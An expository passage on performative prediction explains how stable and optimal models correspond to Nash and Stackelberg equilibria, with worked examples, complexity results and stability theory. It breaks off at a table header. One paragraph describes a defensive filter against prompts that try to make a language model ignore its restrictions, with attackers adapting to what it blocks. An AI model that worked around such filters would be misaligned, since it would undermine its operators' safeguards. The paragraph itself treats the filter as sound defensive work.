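# Performative stability and optimality as Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

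## Predictions that change their own data, and two kinds of game

Performative prediction is the area of machine-learning theory that studies predictive models whose use changes the data they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), which established the field, begins with the example of a bank that charges a loan applicant a high interest rate because its model predicts a high risk of default. The high rate makes the loan harder to repay, which raises the risk further. The model's score may have been a fair estimate of the risk at an ordinary rate, but it is now an underestimate because the bank acted on it.

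The interest rate can also change who borrows. In the stylized lending market of *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026), low-risk borrowers are more sensitive to cost, so a higher rate drives them away and leaves the lender with a riskier pool. Some applicants also respond to the model itself. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues suggest in *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) that the bank might handle the rate's effect on default by predicting default separately for each rate. They consider it harder to handle customers who learn what the model rewards and change their payment patterns to suit it, because the correlations in the old records then stop holding.

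Economists worried about this long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, trace the worry to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast with any authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, gave a partial answer by showing that if the outcome depends continuously on the forecast, at least one forecast comes true after it is published.

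A bank that sees its model drift out of date will normally retrain, repeatedly fitting the best model to the data that the previous one produced. If this process settles down, the bank has a model that fits the loans its own lending brings about, and it sees no reason in its records to change it. But another model, which the bank never tried, might make the loans easier to predict and the errors smaller. The settled model is *stable*, and the model that performs best after the data have responded to it is *optimal*. Several authors have matched stability to the Nash equilibrium and optimality to the Stackelberg equilibrium, two older concepts from game theory. How good the match is depends on the exact definitions.

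### Stable and optimal models

The learner is whoever trains and deploys the model, and the population is the people or processes whose data respond to it. The learner chooses a model by setting its parameters, written θ. A loss function measures how bad a prediction is given the actual outcome, often as the squared difference between the two. In ordinary supervised learning, the data come from one fixed distribution, and the learner looks for the θ with the lowest expected loss on it.

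Perdomo and colleagues keep the rest of this setup but replace the fixed distribution with a distribution map, D(θ), a rule that gives the data distribution resulting from deploying model θ. The map doesn't specify why the data depend on the model. The cause could be interest rates, applicants gaming the score, or anything else. The map also has no memory. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out, deploying the same model at any two moments leads to the same distribution, and the framework excludes every cause of change except the deployed model.

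The model now matters to the loss in two places, as the thing under evaluation and as the cause of the data. It helps to let these be two different models for a moment:

Risk(θ, D(φ)) = the expected loss of model θ on the data that model φ brings about.

While φ is in use, the learner can estimate this quantity for any θ it likes, simply by scoring θ on the data it is already collecting. What the learner actually suffers, though, is the loss of the deployed model on its own data. That is the performative risk:

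PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model θ_S is stable if it has the lowest expected loss on the data its own deployment brings about:

Risk(θ_S, D(θ_S)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ_S)) for every θ.

A model θ_O is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all available models:

Risk(θ_O, D(θ_O)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ)) for every θ.

The tests for stability and optimality use different data. To test a deployed model for stability, the learner scores every rival on the data that the deployed model produced. To test it for optimality, the learner has to score each rival on the data that rival would produce, which the learner usually does not have. A bank can therefore check stability from its current records by refitting the model and seeing whether the new one beats the old. No such check exists in general for optimality, because a deployed model's records don't show how the population would respond to a different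 model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber for this reason.

One inequality holds without any assumptions. A stable model is among the available models, so PR(θ_O) ≤ PR(θ_S) always.

### The coin example

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate both definitions with a biased coin, which is simple enough to solve by hand. Before each toss the learner sees a feature X, equal to +1 or −1, and has to give a probability of heads. The true probability is 1/2 + aX, so that a measures how strongly the coin leans in the direction of X. The learner's prediction is 1/2 + θX. What makes the problem performative is that the lean depends on the prediction:

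a = b + εθ.

Here b is the lean the coin would have if predictions had no influence, and ε is how strongly the coin responds to predictions. In this example, b = 0.1 and ε = 0.3. In the lender's case, heads means a default, and X = +1 marks applicants with a poor credit history. The more the model raises their predicted risk because of that history, the more often they default.

Now the loss. Let Y be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The squared error is (Y − 1/2 − θX)², which expands to

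(Y − 1/2)² − 2θX(Y − 1/2) + θ²X².

The first term is 1/4 whichever way the coin lands, and the last is θ², since X² = 1. In the middle term, Y − 1/2 has mean aX once X is given, so the whole term averages to −2aθ. The learner's expected loss is therefore

1/4 − 2aθ + θ².

If a is held fixed, the learner's best response is θ = a, which means predicting the coin's actual lean. This leaves a loss of 1/4 − a², so a coin with a stronger lean is easier to predict.

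A stable model must satisfy both θ = a and a = b + εθ, so θ = b/(1 − ε) = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.143. Retraining approaches this value quickly. If a learner starts with θ = 0.1, the right model for a coin nobody has made predictions about, the lean after deployment is 0.13. The learner refits to 0.13, and the lean moves to 0.139. It refits again, and the lean moves to about 0.142.

For the optimal model, the learner puts a = b + εθ into the loss *before* minimizing:

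PR(θ) = 1/4 − 2bθ + (1 − 2ε)θ².

The minimum is at θ = b/(1 − 2ε) = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.

| Model | θ | Lean a after deployment | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted before any deployment | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.2340 |
| Stable | 0.143 | 0.143 | 0.2296 |
| Optimal | 0.250 | 0.175 | 0.2250 |

The optimal model is miscalibrated. When X = +1, it predicts heads with probability 0.75, but heads comes up with probability 0.675. The exaggerated prediction biases the coin further, and the resulting gain in predictability lowers the loss by more than the miscalibration raises it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss steering, as opposed to learning, which fits the data as they are.

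Retraining never reaches the optimal model because that model does worse on the data the stable model produces. On that data, where the lean is 0.143, the optimal model would have a loss of about 0.2411, compared with 0.2296 for the stable model. Its advantage appears only after it is deployed and the data change in response. The advantage is modest here, about 2 percent of the loss, but this is for ε = 0.3, and other values give very different gaps.

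### Why neither notion implies the other

The coin example shows that neither stability nor optimality implies the other. When the optimal model is deployed, the lean is 0.175, so θ = 0.175 fits the resulting data best, and a learner that retrained would immediately move away from the optimum. According to Perdomo and colleagues, the stable and optimal models in this example coincide only when ε = 0, when predictions have no effect and the problem is ordinary supervised learning.

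Sometimes no stable model exists. In another example from the same paper, the learner predicts an outcome by choosing a number θ between 0 and 1, again with squared loss. The outcome is 0 if θ is at least 1/2 and 1 if θ is smaller. No prediction equals the outcome it causes, so retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. There is still an optimal model, θ = 1/2, with a loss of 1/4, because any other choice is further from the outcome it causes. The jump in the distribution map rules out stability here. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable model does exist when the distribution changes smoothly enough with θ, the loss is convex and continuous, and the learner chooses from a closed and bounded set of models.

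In a worse case, the stable model exists and is unique but is the worst choice available. Mendler-Dünner and Zrnic (2024) show this in *Introduction to Performative Prediction* by setting b = 0 in the coin example. The coin then has no lean of its own, and the performative risk is 1/4 + (1 − 2ε)θ². For ε below 1, the only stable model is θ = 0, which always predicts even odds. When ε is between 1/2 and 1, the coefficient of θ² is negative, so θ = 0 *maximizes* the risk. With ε = 0.7, θ = 0 gives a risk of 0.25, while θ = 0.5 gives only 0.15. But θ = 0.5 leads to a lean of 0.35, so a learner that retrains moves to θ = 0.35, then to 0.245, and converges to zero, with the risk rising at every step.

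Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, prove that this can happen beyond the coin example. They construct a problem with a strongly convex loss (roughly, bowl-shaped, so that any fixed data has a single best model) whose only stable model has the highest performative risk. By allowing a wider range of models, they can make the gap between that risk and the lowest possible risk as large as they like.

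Perdomo and colleagues prove that when the loss is strongly convex and not too sensitive to changes in the data, every stable model lies within a certain distance of every optimal one, and that this distance is proportional to the strength of the response. In the coin example with ε = 0.05, the stable model is 0.105 and the optimal one is 0.111, a difference that would rarely matter. Miller and colleagues reply that in many settings the constants in the theorem are so large that the bound excludes nothing, as in their own worst-case example. The theorem is therefore good evidence that stable and optimal models are close when the response is weak, but little evidence when it is strong.

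### Nash and Stackelberg equilibria

Game theory similarly distinguishes games in which players choose at the same time from games in which they choose in turn. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2016) recounts the textbook case of two firms that compete on the quantity they produce. A firm that can fix its quantity before the other decides may do much better than it would if both decided at the same time.

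Take two players, a leader who chooses s and a follower who chooses r, with payoffs u_L(s, r) and u_F(s, r). (The learner's payoff would be its loss with a minus sign.) A best response is the choice that serves a player best, given what the other player has chosen. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices, each a best response to the other:

s\* maximizes u_L(s, r\*) over s, and r\* maximizes u_F(s\*, r) over r.

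Neither player can then gain by changing course alone. In a Stackelberg equilibrium the leader chooses first, knowing that the follower will see the choice and best respond to it. Write BR(s) for that best response. Then

s\* maximizes u_L(s, BR(s)) over s, and r\* = BR(s\*).

In the Nash condition, the leader compares its options while holding the follower's choice fixed, whereas in the Stackelberg condition it accounts for how the follower's choice would change with each option.

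Conitzer uses a small table to show how the order of moves can affect a game's outcome. Each cell lists the leader's payoff first and the follower's second.

| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Up | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Leader: Down | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both players choose at once, the leader plays Up, because Up gives the leader one unit more than Down against either column. The follower can work this out and plays Left. This is the only Nash equilibrium, and the leader gets 1. Now suppose the leader moves first and cannot change the move. The follower still plays Left after Up, but prefers Right after Down, which gives the leader 2. So the leader plays Down, even though Down is worse than Up against either column when the follower's choice is held fixed.

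This works only if the leader is bound by its choice. Conitzer notes that merely announcing Down would achieve nothing. Once the follower had settled on Right, the leader would switch to Up and collect 3. The follower foresees this and plays Left anyway. The Stackelberg equilibrium therefore assumes commitment, the leader's ability to keep its choice in place after the follower has responded.

The definition also needs a rule for ties. Suppose the leader in the table can commit to a coin flip between Up and Down. The follower is then indifferent between Left and Right, but the leader's average payoff is 2.5 if the follower chooses Right and 0.5 if the follower chooses Left. The usual convention is to break ties in the leader's favor, as *Pure or Unstable* (2026) specifies in its definition of a "strong" Stackelberg equilibrium.

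Given that convention about ties, moving first cannot hurt a leader who is free to commit to its own Nash choice, because it can always get the Nash payoff that way. Moving first can hurt a leader who lacks that option. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) gives the example of matching pennies, in which each player picks heads or tails and one wins what the other loses. In the only Nash equilibrium, both players randomize evenly and break even on average, but a leader who has to commit openly to one side of the coin loses every time.

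The term "Nash equilibrium" can refer to either game. The Stackelberg outcome is itself a Nash equilibrium of the sequential game, in which a strategy for the follower is a complete plan of replies. Kehrenberg and colleagues use the term in something like this sense when they write that the Nash equilibrium corresponds to performative optimality. Most papers use it for the game in which both players choose at once, where Down and Right are *not* an equilibrium because the leader would rather play Up. From here on, "Nash equilibrium" without qualification refers to an equilibrium of this simultaneous game.

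In performative prediction, the learner is the leader and the population is the follower, and the distribution map gives the population's best response. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* (2022) acknowledges that the utility behind this best response may be left unspecified. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) defines stable and optimal models and relates each to an equilibrium. A stable model is the learner's strategy in a Nash equilibrium between learner and population, and an optimal model is the learner's strategy in a Stackelberg equilibrium where the learner moves first.

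## Stable models as Nash equilibria

Anagnostides and colleagues state the correspondence between stable models and Nash equilibria in one sentence, without proof. The proof takes only a few lines, but it requires treating the population as a player with its own choice and loss.

Let the population choose a, and let P(a) be the distribution of the data that results. The learner's loss is then Risk(θ, P(a)). Write C(θ, a) for the population's loss. It depends on θ because people care what the model predicts about them, and on a because changing one's behavior or one's records costs something. Suppose that for every θ exactly one choice of a minimizes C(θ, a), and call it BR(θ). The distribution map is then

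D(θ) = P(BR(θ)).

The claim is that θ is stable exactly when θ and BR(θ) form a Nash equilibrium.

In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can lower its loss by changing its own choice alone. The population can't, because BR(θ) is by definition its best response to θ. The learner can't if and only if

Risk(θ, P(BR(θ))) ≤ Risk(θ′, P(BR(θ))) for every θ′.

Since P(BR(θ)) is D(θ), this inequality is the definition of a stable model. The model θ cannot be in equilibrium with any other a, because BR(θ) is the only best response to θ.

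Only that last step uses uniqueness. If the population has more than one best response, a stable model still gives an equilibrium, but the game can also have equilibria that don't correspond to stable models. Suppose the population in the coin example were indifferent between all values of a and chose 0.1 + 0.3θ. Every a would be a best response to every θ, so θ = a = 0.2 would be a Nash equilibrium. But a learner that deployed 0.2 would get a lean of 0.16 and would then refit.

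For the coin example proper, one suitable loss for the population is

C(θ, a) = ½(a − b)² − εθa.

The term ½(a − b)² penalizes the population for moving the lean away from its natural value, and εθa is what the population gains by moving it in the direction of the prediction. The derivative with respect to a is a − b − εθ, which is zero at a = b + εθ, as required. The learner's best response is θ = a, and the two best-response lines cross at 0.143, the stable model. Many other choices of C would give the same response and therefore the same equilibrium, because the proof uses C only to find BR(θ). This makes the construction easy to apply, perhaps too easy, since one can write down a C even for a population that has no goal.

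### Why the players choose at once

Loan applicants see the interest rate before they decide whether to borrow, and people who game a classifier must first know something about it. Because these events are sequential, modeling them as a simultaneous game may seem odd.

The Nash condition still fits because a learner that retrains holds the data fixed while it compares models. The bank takes last quarter's loans, works out which model would have predicted them best, and deploys that model. It does not account for how the loans would have differed under the new model. Anagnostides and colleagues explain the correspondence by noting that the learner picks the model that is best for the *current* distribution.

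In both the simultaneous and the sequential game, the population ends up with its best response to the model in use, whether it saw the model or correctly guessed it. The games differ only when the learner considers switching from θ to θ′. In the simultaneous game, the learner would still face the old a after switching, whereas a real bank would soon face BR(θ′). The Nash condition therefore evaluates each rival model on data that would change if the learner deployed it. This makes the condition a poor forecast of what would happen after a switch, but an accurate description of how a learner that retrains chooses a model.

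A game with only one player yields the same stable models. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction*, a set of slides by Piliouras and Yu on their work with several learners, describes the single-learner problem as a game that the learner plays against itself. The learner's deployed model determines the data, and the learner then looks for the best response to those data. The two-player version also explains why the data change with the model, which is useful when the people in the data are making choices.

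### Retraining as alternating best responses

In the game, retraining is a simple procedure in which the players take turns. The population best responds to the current model, the learner best responds to the resulting data, and so on:

a_t = BR(θ_t), and θ_{t+1} minimizes Risk(θ, P(a_t)).

If retraining converges, each choice is a best response to the other, so the limit is a Nash equilibrium. Perdomo and colleagues therefore regard retraining as a process that moves toward equilibrium, whereas practitioners had tended to see it as an endless effort to keep up with changing data.

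In the coin example, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by ε, which is why retraining closes in on it so quickly. Perdomo and colleagues prove a general version of this, which depends on the ratio

ρ = Lβ/α.

L measures how far the data distribution can move, in earth mover's distance, when the model moves by one unit. This distance is the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. β measures how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point moves by one unit, and α measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. Moving the model by one unit moves the data by at most L, which changes the slope by at most Lβ, which shifts the best model by at most ρ = Lβ/α. If ρ is below 1, every round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and the process converges to the only stable model.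 In the coin example, α and β are both 2 and L is ε, so ρ equals ε, which is 0.3.

Retraining can already fail at ρ = 1. For example, suppose a coin has b = 0 and ε = −1, so that its bias is always opposite to the prediction. The model θ = 0 is stable and gives the unique equilibrium, but players who take turns best responding can fail to reach it. A learner that starts at 0.2 refits to −0.2, then to 0.2, and keeps alternating forever. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example of this form.

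### The fixed-point argument

Whether an equilibrium exists is an older question. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied it in 1954 and distinguished private predictions, which nobody acts on, from public ones, which can change events. They studied prices, while Herbert Simon studied election forecasts, which may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the argument in its simplest form. Let the forecast y and the outcome both lie between 0 and 1, and let R(y) be the outcome that forecast y causes. Since R(0) is at least 0 and R(1) is at most 1, the difference R(y) − y is at least 0 at y = 0 and at most 0 at y = 1. If R is continuous, the difference must be zero for some y between 0 and 1, and that forecast comes true when published. In the coin example, R(θ) = b + εθ, and the difference is zero at θ = b/(1 − ε).

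With more than one parameter, theorists prove that a stable model exists by using the fixed-point theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani instead of the intermediate value theorem. John Nash had used both fixed-point theorems a few years earlier to prove that every finite game has an equilibrium, so stable models also resemble Nash equilibria in how theorists prove that they exist.

In the 1954 setting, a forecast that equals its outcome has no error, so no other forecast can beat it, and a stable forecast is also optimal. In machine learning, perfect prediction may be impossible. The stable model of the coin predicts the coin's lean correctly but still has a loss of 0.2296, because individual tosses remain random. A model that steers the coin can lower that loss. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner attribute the gap between stability and optimality to this difference between the two settings.

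Zhu and Han (2026), in *Performative Scenario Optimization*, use the same argument for decisions under a safety constraint. An operator wants to minimize an objective while keeping the probability of failure below a set tolerance, and the decision in force affects how failures arise. They apply this to a filter that blocks prompts meant to make a language model ignore its restrictions. Attackers see what the filter blocks and write different prompts. For any decision x in force, let Φ(x) be the set of decisions that minimize the objective among those that would be safe enough under the conditions x creates. A solution is a decision x\* that belongs to Φ(x\*). This matches the definition of a stable model, except that the data determine which decisions are allowed, while the objective stays fixed.

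Zhu and Han use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a solution exists if the conditions vary continuously with the decision and some technical assumptions hold. They also prove that repeated best responses converge to a unique solution if a constant K, which plays the role of ρ, is below 1. K rises with the sensitivity of the environment and falls when the cost function is more sharply curved or the constraint leaves more slack. The operator doesn't need a model of the attackers. It collects a sample of cases under the current decision, picks the lowest-cost decision that would have handled every case, deploys it and samples again. If the sample sizes grow logarithmically, this process also converges to the solution with probability 1.

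### What the learner can check

The main attraction of this view is that a learner can test for equilibrium without knowing the population's loss or cost of gaming. In a Nash equilibrium, each player best responds to the other. The data that arrive after deployment are already the population's best response, so the learner only has to check its own, by refitting the model to those data and seeing whether its loss falls.

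The test also gives a number. In the coin example, the learner's expected loss can be rewritten as

1/4 − a² + (θ − a)²,

so (θ − a)² is the most that the learner could gain by refitting to the data it has. For the optimal model, with θ = 0.25 and a = 0.175, this is about 0.0056. A learner can estimate that quantity from its own records, to within ordinary sampling error, even if it has never heard of b or ε.

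### How hard stable models are to find

A model that is easy to test may still be hard to find. Christos Papadimitriou introduced a class for problems of this kind, PPAD, in 1994. Every problem in PPAD has a solution, and a proposed solution is easy to check. The standard illustration is an enormous network of one-way streets in which each junction has at most one street leading in and at most one leading out. The task is to find an end, given a junction where a route begins. That route must end, but it may be exponentially long, and nobody knows an efficient method that always finds an end. A problem is PPAD-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield efficient algorithms for every problem in PPAD. Finding a Nash equilibrium in a general two-player game is PPAD-hard, and most theorists doubt that any efficient algorithm for it exists.

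Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a stable model is exactly as hard, even when ρ is barely above 1. The core of the proof is simple. Take a squared loss, and a population whose data all sit at a single point g(θ). The best refit to those data is g(θ) itself, so θ is stable exactly when θ = g(θ). Now let T be any continuous function whose fixed points are hard to find, and set

g(θ) = (1 − λ)θ + λT(θ), with λ small.

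If θ = g(θ), then θ = T(θ), so finding the stable model solves the hard problem of finding a fixed point of T. A small λ keeps ρ close to 1, because g then changes the model only slightly. However, a small λ also shrinks the error, since θ − g(θ) = λ(θ − T(θ)). The learner therefore has to find the stable model very accurately to get a useful approximate fixed point of T.

The hardness result therefore always ties ρ to an accuracy δ, the amount by which a model may miss the stability condition. In the sharpest version, which needs only a squared loss and a linear response, the problem is PPAD-hard for ρ up to 1 + δ/0.0147. At δ = 0.001, the hard cases have a ρ of at most about 1.07. If the learner accepts a larger δ, the theorem covers only larger values of ρ.

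Below this threshold there are efficient methods that work even when retraining cycles. When ρ is at most 1, refitting shows the learner which side of the current model every stable model lies on. The learner can discard the other side and try a point in the middle of what remains, without adopting the refitted model. With the coin that leans against its prediction, a learner at 0.2 refits to −0.2 and concludes that the stable model lies below 0.2. At −0.1 it refits to 0.1 and concludes that the stable model lies above −0.1. Repeating this soon brings the learner close to the stable model at zero. The ellipsoid method extends the idea to many parameters, and Anagnostides and colleagues show that it still works when ρ is slightly above 1.

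| ρ | Retraining | Finding a stable model to accuracy δ |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Converges | Efficient |
| Exactly 1 | Can cycle | Efficient |
| Above 1 by a small multiple of δ⁴ | Can fail | Efficient; time grows with log(1/δ) |
| Above 1 by a small multiple of δ | Can fail | Possible in time polynomial in 1/δ |
| Above 1 by a larger multiple of δ | Can fail | PPAD-hard |

The fourth row comes from a 2025 algorithm by Jelena Diakonikolas. Anagnostides and colleagues cite it to show that their hardness result can't be strengthened much. They also prove a lower bound that doesn't depend on unproven assumptions about PPAD. For some populations with ρ just above 1, the number of refits needed by any method that learns about the population only by refitting grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

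These are worst-case results, and the proofs construct populations whose fixed points are hard to find. With a single parameter and a continuous response, a learner can always find a stable model by bisection, however large ρ is. So the theorem probably rules out a general-purpose method, but it doesn't show that a particular lender's problem is hard. It is also somewhat indirect support for the game interpretation, because the proof is about fixed points in general and its population is a formula with no loss of its own.

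Another hardness result in the same paper starts from an actual two-player game. In strategic classification, people change their features, at a cost, to get a better decision. The standard version takes these costs as given, but Anagnostides and colleagues also consider a learner whose choice of classifier sets them, much as a regulator decides what to audit and how heavily to punish. They start with any two-player game whose payoffs are all 0 or 1. Each column of the payoff table becomes a classifier, and each row becomes a point the whole population can move to. The labels a classifier assigns give the learner the column player's payoffs. The costs give the population the row player's payoffs, scaled up so much that the labels hardly affect its choice. A stable point is then very nearly a Nash equilibrium of the original game, so finding one is PPAD-hard. Both sides may randomize, and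 the population responds to the learner's probabilities rather than to the classifier drawn.

The proof relies heavily on the learner's control of the costs. For ordinary strategic classification, where finding an optimal classifier is NP-hard, Anagnostides and colleagues leave open how hard it is to find a stable one. They suspect it may be easier, because the payoffs have a more restricted form.

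### When retraining does not settle

Some problems have no stable model. In the earlier example where the outcome drops from 1 to 0 once the prediction reaches 1/2, the learner is in effect playing matching pennies against the outcome. That game's only equilibrium is randomized, which suggests letting the learner randomize.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, extend the definition of stability to a mixture, a probability distribution over models. The learner draws a model θ from the mixture, deploys it and receives data from D(θ). The mixture is stable to within δ if

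average of Risk(θ, D(θ)) ≤ average of Risk(θ′, D(θ)) + δ for every fixed θ′,

where both averages run over the draws of θ. The left side is the loss that the learner actually suffers. The right side is the loss that one fixed rival would have had on the same pooled data. If the mixture always draws the same model, this is the old definition.

Farina and Perdomo's main theorem concerns algorithms that update a model round by round. The regret of such an algorithm after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. A no-regret algorithm is one whose regret per round shrinks to zero even if an opponent picks the data after seeing the model. A population that responds to the model is such an opponent. They prove that if a learner runs a no-regret algorithm for T rounds and then draws at random from the T models it deployed, that mixture is stable to within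 Regret/T, in expectation over the data. They assume a bounded loss but nothing about the distribution map, which may be discontinuous or arbitrarily sensitive to the model.

The proof is short because the definition of stability is close to a statement about regret. Regret compares losses on the data points the learner saw, while stability compares expected losses. The difference averages out to zero because each data point comes from the distribution induced by the model in use at the time.

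Ordinary retraining, which fits only the latest data, alternates between 0 and 1 in the matching-pennies example. A learner that instead fits the average of all past outcomes, starting from 0, goes through 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approaches 1/2. About half of its outcomes are 0 and half are 1, so the best fixed prediction for the pooled data is 1/2, and the learner's average loss approaches the loss of that prediction. The mixture also approaches the optimal model here, though Farina and Perdomo point out that this isn't true in general.

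With a strongly convex loss, retraining on all past data gives a δ that shrinks roughly like log(T)/T. Gradient descent, which adjusts the model a little after each data point, gives a rate of 1/√T for any convex loss with bounded slope. The theorem allows jumps, which matters because institutions often act on cutoffs. Farina and Perdomo cite a study of Wisconsin public schools, which give extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a certain level. The graduation rate jumps at the cutoff, and a small change in the model can move a student across it.

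A stable mixture is a weaker equilibrium than a Nash equilibrium, so none of this contradicts the hardness result. Players in a Nash equilibrium randomize independently, but here the population responds to the particular model the learner has drawn, so the model and the data are correlated. No single fixed model would beat the mixture, but the learner might gain by changing some of the draws and leaving others alone. Game theorists call such an arrangement a coarse correlated equilibrium.

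The matching-pennies example shows how much weaker this form of stability is. Whenever the learner deploys 1/2, the outcome is 0, and whenever it deploys a slightly lower value, the outcome is 1. The mixture looks stable only if the learner pools its records, because the records for each model, taken separately, would give it a reason to retrain.

The no-regret approach also requires many model deployments, and the number grows like a power of 1/δ. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, point out that a large platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but change its model only a few dozen times a year. For convex losses, they give an algorithm that needs about d·log(1/δ) deployments, where d is the number of parameters, and they show that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case.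 The algorithm repeatedly cuts down the space of possible solutions, as the ellipsoid method does.

The same paper shows when a learner doesn't need to randomize. If ρ is at most 1 and the mixture meets a slightly stronger condition, which the new algorithm guarantees, the learner can average the parameters of the models in the mixture, and the resulting model is stable. This gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game, even at ρ = 1, where retraining can cycle. Averaging doesn't help when the response has jumps. In the matching-pennies example, the average is close to 1/2, but no single model is stable.

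## Optimal models as Stackelberg equilibria

A learner that knows how the population will respond can compare models by evaluating each on the data it would produce, whereas retraining holds the data fixed. The learner therefore chooses as the leader does in a sequential game.

Perdomo and colleagues describe lending as a Stackelberg game because applicants respond to a model that is already in use. The description also fits because one applicant among a hundred thousand has almost no effect on the next model and may as well take the current one as given, whereas the bank's choice affects all of them at once. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) add a practical reason to plan as a leader. Institutions often keep their classifiers secret to prevent gaming, but details leak, outsiders can work out the rules from past decisions, and regulations sometimes require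 disclosure. Hardt and colleagues therefore look for classifiers that still work when applicants know them.

### Substituting the population's response

Take the same two players as for the Nash equilibrium, and assume again that the population's best response is unique. The learner's loss is Risk(θ, P(a)), and a leader knows that a will be BR(θ), so it solves

minimize Risk(θ, P(BR(θ))) over θ.

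Since P(BR(θ)) = D(θ), the leader minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ)), which is the performative risk PR(θ). A model is therefore the leader's choice in a Stackelberg equilibrium exactly when it is optimal.

In the coin example, the substitution puts a = b + εθ into the loss 1/4 − 2aθ + θ². The slope of the result shows what a leader takes into account and a retraining learner leaves out:

slope of PR = 2(θ − a) − 2εθ.

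The first term is the effect of raising θ while the coin's lean stays fixed. The second, the steering term, is the effect of raising θ through the lean. At the stable model, θ = 0.143, the first term is zero, so retraining leaves θ unchanged. The steering term is about −0.086, so a leader would raise θ. At the optimal model, θ = 0.25, the terms are 0.15 and −0.15, which cancel. More generally, if the loss is smooth and θ is not at the edge of its range, a stable model can be optimal only if the steering term is also zero there.

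### The leader's guarantee

The inequality PR(θ_O) ≤ PR(θ_S) means that the learner does at least as well when it leads as in the Nash equilibrium at θ_S. If it led by deploying θ_S, the population would respond with BR(θ_S), and the learner's loss would be PR(θ_S), the same as in that equilibrium. It has a reason to deploy another model only if that lowers its loss. When best responses are unique, every Nash equilibrium in which neither side randomizes comes from a stable model, so the learner does at least as well by leading as in any of them.

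The argument also covers the stable mixtures of Farina and Perdomo. If a learner draws its model from a mixture, its expected risk is the average of PR(θ) over the draws, which can't be lower than the lowest value of PR. This depends on the population responding to the model actually drawn. If the population had to respond before the draw, as the follower does in ordinary matching pennies, the learner might need to randomize to do as well as in the Nash equilibrium.

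The guarantee holds for a leader that knows BR and can find the minimum, though the gain may be zero.

### Strategic classification

In most work on performative prediction, the population's loss C is only a formal device, but in strategic classification the distribution map is a best response by definition. *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback* therefore singles out strategic classification as a case with an explicit Stackelberg structure.

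Hardt and colleagues call the two players Jury and Contestant. They motivate the game with a finding that the number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school. A school that admitted students on this basis would soon find that parents had bought an attic full of unread books. Formally, there is a true classifier h, which labels each feature vector x as +1 or −1. Jury publishes a classifier f. Contestant, who knows f, then chooses a function Δ, where Δ(x) is what a person with features x changes them to. The payoffs are

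Jury: the probability that f(Δ(x)) = h(x);

Contestant: the average of f(Δ(x)) − c(x, Δ(x)), where c is the cost of the change.

Going from −1 to +1 is worth 2, so people pay up to 2 to be accepted. Jury's accuracy is measured against labels that depend on the *original* features, since buying books doesn't make anyone a better student. Perdomo and colleagues use this setup to define D(θ). A sample from D(θ) is a person's features and true outcome, with the features replaced by that person's best response to the model and the outcome unchanged.

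Contestant stands for a whole population, but people don't have to coordinate. One person's payoff doesn't depend on what anyone else does, so the Δ that maximizes the average payoff also maximizes each person's payoff. In other Stackelberg games, the followers' payoffs do depend on each other. In the economic version that Kehrenberg and colleagues describe, several firms follow a leader and all of them affect the market price, so each follower has to predict the others. Kehrenberg and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the followers act as one.

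### A threshold with many stable points

Suppose applicants' scores are uniform between 0 and 1, and applicants with a score of at least 0.5 are qualified. The learner accepts everyone at or above a threshold t. Acceptance adds 1 to an applicant's utility, and raising a score subtracts 5 per unit, so nobody will raise a score by more than 0.2. Applicants with scores between t − 0.2 and t raise them to exactly t, and everyone else keeps their original score. The learner therefore accepts everyone whose original score was at least t − 0.2.

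If t is between 0.2 and 0.7, the learner wrongly accepts unqualified applicants with original scores between t − 0.2 and 0.5, so its error rate is 0.7 − t. If t is above 0.7, the learner rejects some qualified applicants, and its error rate is t − 0.7. The optimal threshold is therefore 0.7, where the learner makes no errors because every qualified applicant can reach it and no unqualified applicant can.

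This shape is typical. In *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018) prove that, for a broad class of cost functions, accuracy rises with the threshold up to the Stackelberg choice and falls after it. They also prove that this choice is never below the threshold that would be best if nobody gamed. The higher threshold burdens qualified applicants, who have to spend resources to clear it.

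To test whether t is stable, we hold the data fixed. If t is between 0.6 and 0.7, the data contain nobody between t − 0.2 and t, and a fifth of all applicants are at exactly t. Any other threshold inside this gap accepts the same people and so has the same error. A threshold below the gap accepts more unqualified applicants. A threshold just above t rejects the whole group at t, in which the unqualified make up 0.7 − t of all applicants and the qualified make up t − 0.5. Rejecting this group reduces error only if the unqualified outnumber the qualified, which happens when t is below 0.6. When t is above 0.7, the data include qualified applicants who were too far from the threshold to reach it, and the learner would lower t to accept them.

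| Threshold t | Error after applicants respond | Lowest error on the same data | Stable? |
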